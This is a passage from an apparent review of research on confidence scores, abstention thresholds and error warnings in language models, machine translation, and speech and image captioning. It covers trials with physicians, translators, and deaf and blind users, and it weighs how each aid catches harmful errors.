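Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on the cost of a review, and the published figures are hard to reconcile. Singh and colleagues assigned a cost of 10 to a missed rare case and 1 to a false alarm. They compared their method with a system that never abstains but uses a threshold suited to those costs. They report that system's average cost as 0.340 in their summary of results and 0.510 in the discussion. With reviews at 0.5 each, a version of their method has a cost of 0.313, which is 39% below the second figure.

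The summary gives a cost of 0.143 for separate thresholds. This can't include reviews at 0.5 each, because reviewing 38.3% of cases would alone cost about 0.19. Adding the reviews brings the total to about 0.33, almost the same as the 0.340 for never abstaining. By this calculation, the extra reviews lower the total cost only if each costs less than about half as much as a false alarm.

The benchmark shows a way around one weakness of cost tiers, where a dropped dose ends up in the ordinary tier. Setting a threshold for each possible *true* label avoids this, because the system must keep the label that is more harmful to miss in its set of possible answers until it has enough evidence against it. This is simple with two labels, but for a transcript, the system could keep "do not drive" in the set only if it had already included it as a possibility.

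### Telling a language model the penalty

All of these methods apply a threshold to the score outside the model. A language model can also abstain without an external threshold, so a user could state in the prompt how serious a mistake would be.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a framework called RiskEval. Under the prompt's scoring rule, the model earns 1 point for a correct answer, gets 0 for abstaining, and loses λ points for a wrong answer. By the same arithmetic as for the editor's review threshold, the model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, 91% for 10, and 99% for 100. Wang and colleagues tried penalties up to 100 on ten models, using school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and very hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

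The models abstained about as rarely with a penalty of 100 as with a small one. Their stated confidence also barely changed, as it should, because a higher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own decisions about when to abstain with a rule that kept an answer only if its stated confidence reached λ/(1 + λ). On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, Gemini 3 Flash rose from −0.517 to −0.169 and GPT-5 nano from −0.688 to −0.004.

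All ten scores were still below 0, the score a model would get by never answering. The outside threshold helped mainly by making the models answer less often. GPT-5 nano, which came closest to 0, stated an average confidence of only 51%, so a threshold of 91% or more would have blocked most of its answers. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% and had a calibration error of 0.50, so the threshold must have let through many of its wrong answers.

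RiskEval applies the same penalty to every question in a prompt, so it tests whether a model acts on a stated penalty, not whether it can identify that a question about a dose deserves more caution than one about a film. The tested models are from 2025, and newer ones may respond better.

### Wording moves abstention more than the stakes do

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effect of the stakes from that of the wording. The prompts used a scoring rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for an abstention, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 is equivalent to raising the RiskEval penalty from 1 to 9.

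Moon ran this test on 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At t = 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the abstention rate rose to 91%. But raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 *lowered* abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

Models that already abstain more than 90% of the time have little room to abstain more. But in four other models, the line containing the words "I abstain" produced abstention rates between 38% and 66%, and the higher threshold added at most 3.4 percentage points. A developer who tried only one prompt could easily conclude that a model abstained because the stakes were high, when it was reacting to those words.

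Some decisions were also inconsistent across thresholds. A model that declines a question at t = 0.5 should also decline it at t = 0.9, unless changing the threshold changes its confidence in the answer. Decisions were inconsistent in this way on an average of 13.5% of the questions, and on 40% for one version.

The models' poor knowledge of their own accuracy doesn't fully explain these results. In another test, Moon told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but they hardly changed how often they abstained on their own answers.

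### How confidence can drive abstention without following the penalty

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions without the option to abstain and recorded the models' confidence. They then asked the same questions with that option. Confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of the other explanations they tested, such as the topic of the question.

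The researchers also changed confidence directly in one model, Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the difference between the model's internal values on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added that difference to its internal values while it answered new questions. The model abstained less when they pushed the values towards high confidence and more when they pushed them the other way. Because the questions stayed the same, this is stronger evidence that confidence affects abstention than a correlation would be.

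The formula Kumaran and colleagues fitted shows how both sets of findings can be true. Leaving out a term for the difficulty of the question, it is

P(abstain) = σ(a + b × confidence),

where σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and b is negative. The size of b determines how strongly confidence affects *which* questions the model declines. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when confidence is −a/b, so this ratio is its threshold. Kumaran and colleagues found that b matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues and Moon found that stating a penalty hardly moves the threshold.

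The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer and advised them to be safe, and this wording alone probably set a cautious threshold. They also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time, so their conclusion applies to models that already use the option to abstain.

In a further experiment, the models were told to choose an answer, rate their confidence and abstain if it was below a given threshold. This made explicit the comparison that models in RiskEval have to work out from the penalty. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they were still far from following it exactly. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when told to abstain only below 10% confidence.

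A threshold applied outside the model is more predictable than asking the model to abstain, because raising it can never increase the number of answers. Moon adjusted P(True) scores on labelled questions and released an answer only if its score exceeded t. The models answered 46% of questions at t = 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. The threshold clearly beat asking the models to abstain at 0.5, but there was no clear difference at 0.75.

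The threshold also depended on having labelled data similar to the questions being answered. When Moon adjusted the scores using one set of trivia questions and applied the same adjustment to a set that included obscure topics, the result at a threshold of 0.75 was worse than never answering. A hospital therefore couldn't safely adjust scores using ordinary sentences and then rely on them for drug doses.

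Moon also tried to train one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to follow the threshold. After training at t = 0.5 and 0.9, it answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. Training at four thresholds mostly fixed this, and the model answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made both trained versions answer more than 90% of the questions at 0.75.

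## Experiments with physicians, translators and other users

When a system abstains or flags a word, a person has to decide what to do next, and tests on stored outputs can't measure how good that decision will be. The most direct evidence on harmful errors comes from a trial with physicians. Quality labels improved the physicians' decisions on average, but a simpler aid helped them stop more of the dangerous translations.

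### Physicians and discharge instructions in Chinese

Mehandru and colleagues ran a randomised trial using the 28 discharge sentences whose Chinese translations bilingual physicians had graded for clinical risk. Sixty-five other physicians, none of whom knew Chinese, saw each English sentence with its translation by Google Translate. They decided whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5.

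Each physician went through all 28 sentences twice, first without help and then with one of two aids. The second time, 30 saw a quality label and 35 saw a backtranslation (the Chinese output translated back into English, also by Google). The label came from COMET-QE, the quality estimator that missed most detached hallucinations in the tests on German. Mehandru and colleagues converted its scores into three labels using cut-offs they had chosen on 125 other sentences.

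| Quality label | Insignificant risk | Mild | Moderate | High | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning consistent with the source | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Most of the meaning retained | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Only some of the meaning preserved | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Of the nine translations with moderate to life-threatening risk, two got the best label, five the middle one and two the worst. A hospital that reviewed every translation below the best label would catch seven of the nine (78%), but would also review seven of the other 19 (37%). Most of those 19 were good translations, so this is close to comparing incorrect translations with correct ones.

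The bilingual physicians also judged whether each translation adequately conveyed the sense of the English, and 13 did not. If these 13 include all nine harmful translations, the other four were errors with little or no clinical risk. Subtracting the harmful translations from the inadequate ones under each label leaves two with the best label, one with the middle label and one with the worst. The same review rule would therefore catch 78% of the harmful errors and 50% of the milder ones.

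That is the right comparison, but the sample is far too small to show whether the labels are related to harm. If they were unrelated, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur about 35% of the time. If one more of the four milder errors had received a lower label, the shares would have been 78% and 75%. The 78% is also very uncertain, since seven out of nine is compatible with a true rate from 40% to 97%.

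### More accurate overall, worse on the dangerous sentences

The main outcome was confidence-weighted accuracy. A physician scored c/5 for a correct decision made with confidence c and lost c/5 for a wrong one, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. A decision was correct if the physician gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one. The published averages appear to be on a scale from −100 to 100.

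The average rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality labels, a statistically significant improvement, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. The gain from the labels could reflect more correct decisions, greater confidence in decisions that were already correct, or both.

The results for individual sentences look very different. Mehandru and colleagues published the share of physicians who decided correctly on seven of the 28.

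| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers to avoid | Mild | 31% | 23% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
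| Seizure medicines | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), an overview of the field, concludes from this trial that quality estimation fails to detect the most clinically severe errors. That conclusion fits the physicians' decisions better than it fits the labels. The life-threatening translation got the worst label, and 80% of the physicians who saw that label withheld the translation. Both high-risk translations got the middle label, which described them as retaining "most of the meaning." A physician can't tell from that description whether the missing part is a polite phrase or the dose of an antibiotic, and about half of the physicians who saw this label handed over the antibiotic instruction.

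Some of the advantage of backtranslation may come from making physicians more suspicious of translations in general. A physician who withheld every translation would be right about all the harmful ones, and the physicians with backtranslations did worse on adequate translations than those with labels. To find out whether backtranslation made harmful errors stand out from mild ones, we would need to know how often physicians withheld translations with each kind of error. The table's only mild-risk sentence doesn't help, because the published results don't show whether its translation was adequate. The 31% could mean that most physicians handed over a faulty translation or that most withheld a good one.

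Making physicians more suspicious may still reduce harm overall. On the six harmful translations in the table, an average of 87% of physicians decided correctly with a backtranslation and 46% with a label. If the other three harmful translations were similar, a physician with backtranslations would stop about 3.7 more of the nine than one with labels. Even if the physician with backtranslations also refused all 15 adequate translations and the one with labels refused none, backtranslation would do less harm overall if handing over a harmful translation did more than about four times as much harm as a needless refusal (15 / 3.7 ≈ 4).

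But the trial deliberately used error-prone sentences. An earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite found a risk of significant harm in only 8% of discharge sentences translated into Chinese. Good translations are much more common at that rate, so the same worst-case calculation gives 28 needless refusals instead of four. Confidence-weighted accuracy gives a needless refusal the same weight as a life-threatening translation, which sets the ratio at one.

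### What a backtranslation adds and hides

A backtranslation lets physicians use their own medical knowledge. The original seizure instruction recommended that the patient resume two medicines and take a third for a week. The Chinese translation, as a human translator rendered it in English, began "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure, suggest we resume" and garbled the name of the third medicine. A physician who sees faults like these knows at once how much they matter. A quality label indicates roughly how much meaning the translation lost, but the physician has to guess which part. In terms of expected harm, the label is about the chance of an error, while the backtranslation gives the physician a basis for estimating how much harm the error could do.

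But back-translation can correct an error that remains in the text the patient reads, as Oksanen's back-translator did when it restored "must" in the farm machinery manuals. It can also introduce errors. One sentence in the trial told a patient that they had lost consciousness after a nurse or doctor placed an intravenous line. The back-translation read, "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." Chinese verbs don't mark tense, so the back-translation may have introduced all the tense errors. COMET-QE gave the Chinese translation its best label, but a physician who judged it by the clumsy English might reject a usable instruction.

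Backtranslation can also reassure people without good reason. Mehandru and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Zouhar and colleagues in which people wrote messages to book a hotel room in a language they didn't speak. Seeing a backtranslation made them much more confident in the translation but didn't improve it.

The physicians in the trial had the opposite reaction. After the experiment, those with backtranslations rated their confidence in using Google Translate for clinical work at 1.6 out of 5, while those with labels rated their confidence in the quality estimator at 2.6. They therefore had less confidence in the tool that had helped them catch more of the dangerous errors. The physicians said they most wanted a yes-or-no verdict, an explanation of where the errors were, and error categories that matter in medicine.

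### Thirteen planted errors and professional editors

Professional translators can read both languages, so a highlight on the output should be more useful to them. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 42 professionals working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six corrected machine translations to provide a reference for the highlights, 24 took part in the main editing experiment, and 12 judged the results.

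The 24 editors corrected the same biomedical abstracts and social media posts, about 6,800 words in all, under one of four conditions:

- No highlights.
- "Oracle" highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.
- "Supervised" highlights from XCOMET, a quality estimator trained on errors that people had marked.
- "Unsupervised" highlights based on the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by running it ten times with random parts switched off and seeing how much each word's log-probability varied.

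Highlights didn't make editors consistently faster. With highlights, Italian editors changed more than twice as much text as they did without them, while Dutch editors changed about a third less. In both languages, editors were at least twice as likely to change highlighted text as other text. Kuhn and colleagues had found that people were similarly drawn to highlighted words in transcripts.

Before producing the highlights, Sarti and colleagues planted 13 critical errors in the translations, including wrong numbers, wrong acronyms and reversed statements. They then counted how many of these errors each method highlighted and how many the editors fixed. Six editors worked under each condition.

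| Condition | Errors marked | Errors fixed | Removed negation fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | – | 44% | 50% |
| Oracle | 65% | 63% | 33% |
| Unsupervised | 100% | 60% | 33% |
| Supervised | 62% | 60% | 50% |

Editors fixed 60% of the critical errors with either method, although the unsupervised method marked every critical error in both languages and the supervised method marked only 62%. Only a trial with editors could reveal this, because a test on stored outputs would rank the unsupervised method far ahead. The unsupervised method highlighted 16% of the Italian text and 20% of the Dutch, so a reversed medical finding looked much like dozens of doubtful but harmless phrases.

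The 100% is probably too flattering as well, because the translation model hadn't made these errors itself.

All three kinds of highlighting raised the share of errors fixed by 16 to 19 percentage points, an encouraging but uncertain result. With six editors and 13 errors, each condition gives 78 chances to fix an error. Even if these chances were independent, the margin of error on a difference would be about 15 points. They aren't, because a careful editor fixes many errors and nearly everyone fixes an obvious one.

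The researchers didn't grade the 13 "critical" errors for harm, and the errors vary widely in seriousness. One was a literal Italian or Dutch translation of the video game title *The Last of Us*, which at least five of the six editors fixed under every condition. Another removed the negation from "No significant differences were found" in a medical abstract, and only two or three of the six fixed it.

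Five of the errors changed numbers, reversed a statement or replaced one enzyme with another. Participants fixed 54% of these without highlights, and highlights raised that share by 6 to 20 percentage points. For the other eight errors, mostly in names and acronyms, highlights raised the share fixed from 38% by 15 to 27 points. This grouping is rough, since a wrong acronym in a medical text can matter a great deal, but it gives no sign that highlights helped more with the more dangerous errors.

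Highlights may also lead editors to trust unmarked text too much. The supervised method failed to mark an invented addition in either language. Three of the six editors who saw that method's highlights fixed the error, compared with all six who worked without highlights. A difference of three editors is too small to prove an effect, but the risk is worth testing.

The editors' opinions were a poor guide to these effects. Most said that the highlights hadn't influenced them or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Ratings of overall quality after editing also differed little between conditions. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys or average quality could therefore miss a change in how many critical errors reached its clients.

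### The same score in different forms

A confidence score can also change how people hear a transcript. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors*, Nowrin and Vertanen (2025) asked 48 people to speak short sentences, listen once to a synthetic voice reading the transcript from Google's recogniser, and decide whether it matched what they had meant to say.

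| Playback | Correct decisions | Average time to listen and decide |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 seconds |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 seconds |
| Slow only if confidence was below a threshold | 85% | 4.9 seconds |
| Beep first if confidence was below the threshold | 79% | 5.4 seconds |

Nowrin and Vertanen report a 12% relative gain in error detection over playback that was always slow (85% versus 76%). Over normal-speed playback, the more natural comparison, the gain was 5 points and could have been due to chance. These percentages also count transcripts that people correctly judged to be free of errors, so they don't show how many more errors people caught.

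The slow playback and the beep used the same score and threshold of 0.93, which had caught 85% of faulty transcripts in a pilot study while flagging 25% of correct ones. Slowing the voice gives a listener more time to hear a wrong word, while a beep only warns that there may be one. That could explain why slowing did better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant either.

People also had trouble locating errors. Across all conditions, they found 62% of deleted words, 49% of substituted words and only 2% of inserted words. Deletions were the easiest to find even though they have no word score, probably because people knew what they had said. Doctors checking their own dictation have the same advantage, but nurses who read the note later don't. Nowrin and Vertanen didn't grade the errors by severity, so a missing "um" counted as much as a missing "not".

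The form of a score can also affect how software uses it. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, passed findings from a chest X-ray classifier to an AI agent, which could accept each finding or ask for further checks such as a second reading by a radiologist. The agent caught 63% of the classifier's errors when it received the classifier's probabilities and uncertainty as numbers, and 79% when it received the same information as a yes-or-no warning. On the findings where the classifier was least stable, the share that the agent confidently got wrong fell from 8.5% to 2.7%.

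This supports the physicians' request for a simple verdict, but whoever sets the warning threshold also decides how much an error matters. Hauke and colleagues chose the threshold that gave equal weight to the share of errors caught and the share of correct findings passed. They didn't grade errors by harm, so missing fluid around the lung counted the same as missing a slightly enlarged heart.

### Trials that show people the severity

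People who can't read the original language need warnings most, because they often can't see misleading errors. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington to help a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps. The visitors read translations of her messages and chose which of two pictures matched each one. In one message, she said she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation had "write" instead of "stepped on", so it seemed to describe a wall of handwritten notes rather than a decorated floor.

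Only some of the planted errors could lead visitors to the wrong picture. Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not errors of meaning, whether or not those affected the choice of picture. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither. Both groups chose the wrong picture more often when the error was misleading. Only 36 of the 452 visitors knew Spanish well enough to detect such errors reliably. The study shows the need for a warning but doesn't test one, because the translations came without confidence scores.

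*Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) comes closest to a direct test of severity labels. The researchers recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish and showed them Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance. Participants decided whether each of 20 translations was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour, first unaided and then with one of four aids. One aid highlighted suspected minor, major and critical errors in different colours. The others were a written assessment by a language model, a backtranslation, and a table of questions and answers from the team's AskQE system.

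Ten of the translations were safe to share, five with no error and five with a minor one. The other ten needed review, and nine of those contained a critical error. To do well, participants therefore had to treat critical errors differently from minor ones.

| Aid | Correct on safe translations | Correct on unsafe translations |
|---|---|---|
| None (all participants) | 73% | 51% |
| Highlights coloured by severity | 75% | 55% |
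| Written assessment | 71% | 68% |
| Backtranslation | 80% | 62% |
| Question table | 85% | 69% |

Without help, participants did no better than chance on the unsafe translations. The severity highlights were the only aid that didn't significantly improve accuracy overall. After seeing them, participants corrected 29 wrong decisions about unsafe translations but also abandoned 16 right ones. With the question table, they corrected 39 and abandoned 12.

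The study doesn't show that severity labels fail. Participants couldn't read the highlighted Spanish words, and one called the highlights "useless" because they didn't explain what the words meant. XCOMET assigned the severity categories automatically, so they may have been wrong. Nobody saw the same highlights in a single colour, so the study can't separate the effect of the severity labels from the effect of highlighting. QE4PE, which also graded its highlights as minor or major, has the same limitation. In its oracle condition, "major" meant that all three reference translators had changed a word, which measures agreement rather than harm.

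Highlights can help with serious errors if readers can see what the marked words correspond to. In *Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting*, Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat (2023) showed bilingual crowd workers Portuguese sentences and their English translations, highlighting pairs of phrases, one in each language, that seemed to differ in meaning. A program found these pairs by deleting corresponding phrases from both texts and checking which deletion made the remaining text most similar.

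With these highlights, the workers found significantly more planted reversals of meaning, such as "harms" in place of "benefits", which they usually missed otherwise. The highlights made no significant difference for a second group of planted errors, mostly invented phrases, which the workers tended to notice anyway but sometimes rated as minor. The highlights therefore helped most with errors that were both serious and hard to see. But they marked differences in meaning of any size, so people still had to judge the severity themselves, and some complained of many false alarms.

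To test severity labels directly, researchers could give two groups of bilingual editors identical highlights, coloured by severity for one group and all in one colour for the other. The errors would need to be ones the translation system had made itself, and people who hadn't seen the colours would need to grade how harmful each one was. The researchers could then compare how many harmful and harmless errors each group let through, and how often editors missed a harmful error that the system had coloured as minor.

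## Studies of captions for deaf and blind users

Captions turn speech into text for deaf people and images into text for blind people. The translators and editors in the experiments above could usually compare an output with its source, but many people who rely on captions can't. A blind cook can tell that a caption is wrong if it calls a tin of green beans "spark plugs", but has no reason to doubt one that calls a tin of pears "peaches".

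Both mistakes come from a survey of 86 blind and low-vision people in the United States by Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. The respondent who reported the pears has a husband with a severe peach allergy, so the harm depends on which fruit is mistaken for the other. He would only miss a dessert if pears were called peaches, but he could end up in hospital if peaches were called pears.

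Another respondent discovered a problem with a medicine only because the prescription was taking too long to finish. More than half of those surveyed said they rarely or never asked a sighted person to check a product caption. Of the 86 respondents, 39 said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medicine label.

### Weighting errors by their effect on understanding

In *Evaluating the Usability of Automatically Generated Captions for People who are Deaf*, Kafle and Huenerfauth (2017) proposed a measure for speech captions that gives some errors more weight than others. They cite research suggesting that many deaf readers look for key words and skip words they can predict. An error in a predictable word should then do little harm, since the reader can guess the word or may never look at it.

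Their Automated-Caption Evaluation (ACE) metric gives each error an impact between 0 and 1:

impact = 0.65 × unpredictability + 0.35 × difference in meaning.

Unpredictability is the entropy of a language model's predictions for the word at that point. It is low for the missing word in "the ___ was barking at the mailman" and high in "the meeting is scheduled on ___". For a substituted word, the difference in meaning is the distance between the vectors for the right and wrong words. Kafle and Huenerfauth chose the weights to fit the results of an earlier study, in which 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people answered questions about passages with recognition errors.

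The score for a whole sentence depends on its worst error:

ACE = highest impact / log(N/n),

where N is the number of words spoken and n is the number of errors. A higher score means a worse caption. In one example, a recogniser changed "lead recruiter for each of those teams" to "relief worker for each of those chains". Another version of the sentence lost only small words such as "on" and "we". Both had a word error rate of 0.25, but the first had an ACE score of 0.65 and the second 0.28.

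Kafle and Huenerfauth then showed another 30 deaf and hard-of-hearing people 45 pairs of captions. The captions in each pair had the same word error rate but different ACE scores. Participants rated each caption on a ten-point scale from "useless" to "useful", and they rated the caption with the better ACE score a median of 2.5 points higher. The ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with ACE and 0.11 with word error rate.

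The comparison between 0.74 and 0.11 is biased against word error rate. All the captions had rates between 0.25 and 0.30, so the rate could hardly explain differences in the ratings. Choosing pairs with contrasting ACE scores probably also raised ACE's correlation. The preference within pairs is better evidence. Because N/n is the inverse of the word error rate, two captions with the same rate can differ in ACE only through their worst error, and readers evidently cared about that error.

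Participants saw the correct sentence above each pair, which a person at a meeting wouldn't have. The ratings therefore measure how bad an error looks to someone who knows what was said, not whether it would mislead someone who has only the captions. ACE could also underrate some dangerous errors. For a deleted word, it replaces the difference in meaning with 0.05 times the number of letters, so a lost "not" gets 0.15 and a lost "unfortunately" gets 0.65. It may also underrate confusion between "fifteen" and "fifty", which probably have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences.

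Kafle and Huenerfauth suggest combining error impact with word uncertainty to warn readers about harmful errors, which would approximate expected harm. A live system can't calculate the difference in meaning, because that requires the correct word, but it can estimate unpredictability from the surrounding text. If it multiplied uncertainty (one minus confidence) by unpredictability, a word with a confidence score of 0.90 and an unpredictability of 0.9 would get 0.09, while a word with scores of 0.80 and 0.2 would get 0.04. The system would mark the first word before the second, even though the first has higher confidence.

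Speech recognisers use context too, so they may give unpredictable words lower confidence scores. Flags based on those scores would then catch more of the errors that damage understanding. Kafle and Huenerfauth didn't test this.

### Marking doubtful words for deaf readers

Deaf students have said that they want doubtful words marked. Samaradiyakara, Pathirage and colleagues (2025), in *Tailored Real-time AR Captioning Interface for Enhancing Learning Experience*, worked with eight students at a school for the deaf in Sri Lanka to design captions for augmented-reality glasses. One student said they could lip-read any words that the captions marked as errors. Lip-reading is a quick check that a blind person using a caption to identify a tin doesn't have.

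The students' own designs included an angry face beside the word and a red squiggly underline like a word processor's. Samaradiyakara and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Berke and colleagues in which caption users preferred italics, underlining, or bold yellow text for uncertain words.

Samaradiyakara and colleagues then had 24 students aged 13 to 19 read classroom captions with five kinds of marking. The researchers marked words with confidence below 0.995, the threshold Berke and colleagues had used. The table gives average ratings out of 5 and the order of preference.

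| Marking | Clear and understandable | Easy to notice without losing focus | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red squiggly underline | 4.2 | 4.3 | 1st |
| Emoticon | 3.9 | 4.4 | 2nd |
| Italics | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3rd |
| None | 1.2 | 1.1 | 4th |
| Bold | 3.3 | 3.1 | 5th |

The students found the underline less distracting than the emoticon, and they ranked bold text below no marking. The low ratings for "none" mean little, since unmarked captions have no cue to notice.

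These ratings measure the students' preferences. They don't show whether the students understood the lesson better or turned to the teacher's lips at the right moments. Kuhn and colleagues found that underlining at a similar threshold didn't help transcript editors correct more errors. Deaf students might make better use of the marks, but the underline looks the same under a doubtful "the" as under a doubtful exam date, and a student can't lip-read every marked word while following a lesson.

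### Blind users' trust and the right threshold

In *AI and Accessibility*, Morris (2020) reports that blind people in a 2017 study she worked on trusted an image captioning system too much, even when its output made little sense. She describes another study in which wrong output from a computer vision system misled blind users about an image so badly that human help couldn't fully correct their understanding. Garg and colleagues mention a test of an object recogniser in which blind participants noticed only about half of the errors.

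Morris argues that how confident a system must be before it labels an image should depend on how the label will be used. A wrong label in an image search wastes a sighted person's time, while a wrong label for a street scene could injure a blind pedestrian. This is a cost-dependent threshold in which the harm from an error depends on the user's situation as well as on the words.

A blind pedestrian is sometimes safer with a lower confidence threshold, because silence can be dangerous too. Suppose stepping in front of a car does 100 units of harm and waiting needlessly does 1. If the pedestrian waits to hear "the road is clear", the system should be at least 99% sure before saying it. If the pedestrian crosses unless warned, the system should say "a car is coming" even when the chance of a car is as low as 1%. A single strict threshold for all captions would suppress the most useful warnings.

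Morris adds that users must be able to understand the scores. "Confidence 0.83" doesn't tell a pedestrian whether to cross.

### Checking each object in a caption

As with transcripts and translations, a score for a whole caption can hide one bad word. Petryk, Darrell and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Token-Level Confidence Improves Caption Correctness*, used the confidence of individual words to choose between captions:

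1. The model writes 25 possible captions for an image and ranks them by likelihood.
2. Starting with the likeliest, a program finds every word that names an object from a fixed list and looks up its confidence.
3. If any object falls below a threshold, the program rejects the caption and moves to the next.
4. If it rejects all 25, it returns the original first choice.

Petryk and colleagues tried two kinds of score. One was the probability the model gave to the word. The other came from a small network trained to predict whether the model's next word would match one that people had used to describe the same image. This network can also use later words in the caption. They set the threshold so that, in a separate set of images, at least 99% of the objects that passed were actually in the image.

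Using plain word probabilities reduced the share of the largest model's captions that mentioned an absent object from 2.79% to 1.81%. Using the trained network reduced it only slightly further, to 1.74%, so for this model the word probabilities already contained most of the useful information.

Some of the replacement captions were vaguer, with "vehicle" instead of "car" or "fruit" instead of "apples". For someone with a peach allergy, "tinned fruit" is safer than a confident "pears", because it shows that the type of fruit is still unknown. But captions that were always vague would be safe without being very useful. Missing details were the most frequent problem in the survey by Garg and colleagues, where one person complained of an app that said only "beans".

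The test treated all objects alike, so an imaginary chair counted as much as an imaginary pair of scissors. It also ignored numbers, brands and negations. The fourth step weakens safety because it returns a caption the program has just rejected. Petryk and colleagues point out that a system could decline to give a caption instead, but they kept the original caption to simplify their comparison.

### Withholding a whole caption

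In *Leveraging Data to Say No*, Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a separate model that decides whether to release a caption. The model converts images and texts into vectors and measures how close they are. A simple version rejects any caption that is too far from its image, but the distance between a good caption and its image varies by subject, so one threshold doesn't suit all images.

Their improved version first looks up similar images in a large collection and averages the vectors of their captions to estimate what a correct caption should look like. It compares the new caption with that estimate. It also makes false variants of the caption by swapping its nouns, and checks whether the original fits better. If the variants fit about as well, the score is low and the system withholds the caption.

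Sarkar and colleagues report the area under the risk–coverage curve, which is the error rate among released captions averaged over all levels of coverage. For captions by Qwen-2.5-VL on a standard set of photographs, this area fell from 0.102 with the simple version to 0.066. On chest X-rays, the general-purpose collection made little difference (0.264 against 0.252). Using a collection of X-rays instead roughly halved the area, to between 0.134 and 0.137.

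In these tests, a caption counts as an error if it isn't similar enough to one written by a person. A caption that names the wrong medicine but otherwise matches the human one could count as a success, and a correct caption in unusual words could count as an error. The results are therefore very weak evidence about harm. However, a developer could adapt the noun swaps to address harm by having the program try "peaches" for "pears" or one medicine for another, and requiring a larger margin when the alternative would be dangerous. Wrong doses and missing negations would need other kinds of swap.

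### Blurred and badly framed photographs

Standard test photographs are easier to caption than the ones blind people often take. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 product photographs taken by blind people, and counted a caption as correct only if it got the product, brand and variety right. GPT-4.1 was right on 98.5% of the clear photographs but 74.9% of those with blur, bad framing, rotation or other problems. The accuracy of Molmo, the weakest of the four, fell from 86.8% to 36.1%. Newer models may cope better.

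The wrong captions could be very detailed. Gemini 2.5 Flash described a blurred photograph of a tin of kidney beans as sliced strawberries in syrup, including the brand and the colours of the lettering. Garg and colleagues didn't measure confidence, but they recommend partial abstention, in which a system leaves out only the details it is unsure of. Here, the system might report only a white tin and ask for another photograph.

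In the earlier paper *Quality-agnostic Image Captioning to Safely Assist People with Vision Impairment*, Yu, Nikandrou and colleagues (2023) tried to make confidence more reliable on such photographs. They made a distorted copy of each training photograph, for example by blurring, cropping or rotating it. They then trained two linked networks, one on the originals and one on the copies, to produce the same captions, and penalised differences between their predictions. Only the first network writes captions when the system is in use.

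On the hardest photographs, which at most two of five sighted people could describe, the calibration error was 44% lower than for the older model the researchers started from. There was little difference on easier photographs. Caption quality barely changed on the hardest ones, so the improvement was in the confidence scores. But better calibration doesn't guarantee that the scores will be better at separating correct captions from incorrect ones.

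None of these caption studies rates how harmful errors are and compares the confidence scores of harmful and harmless errors. Yu and colleagues come closest, with four sample photographs.

| Photograph | Older model | Confidence | New model | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back of a pill bottle | White bottle with black text | 0.47 | Bottle of medicine | 0.35 |
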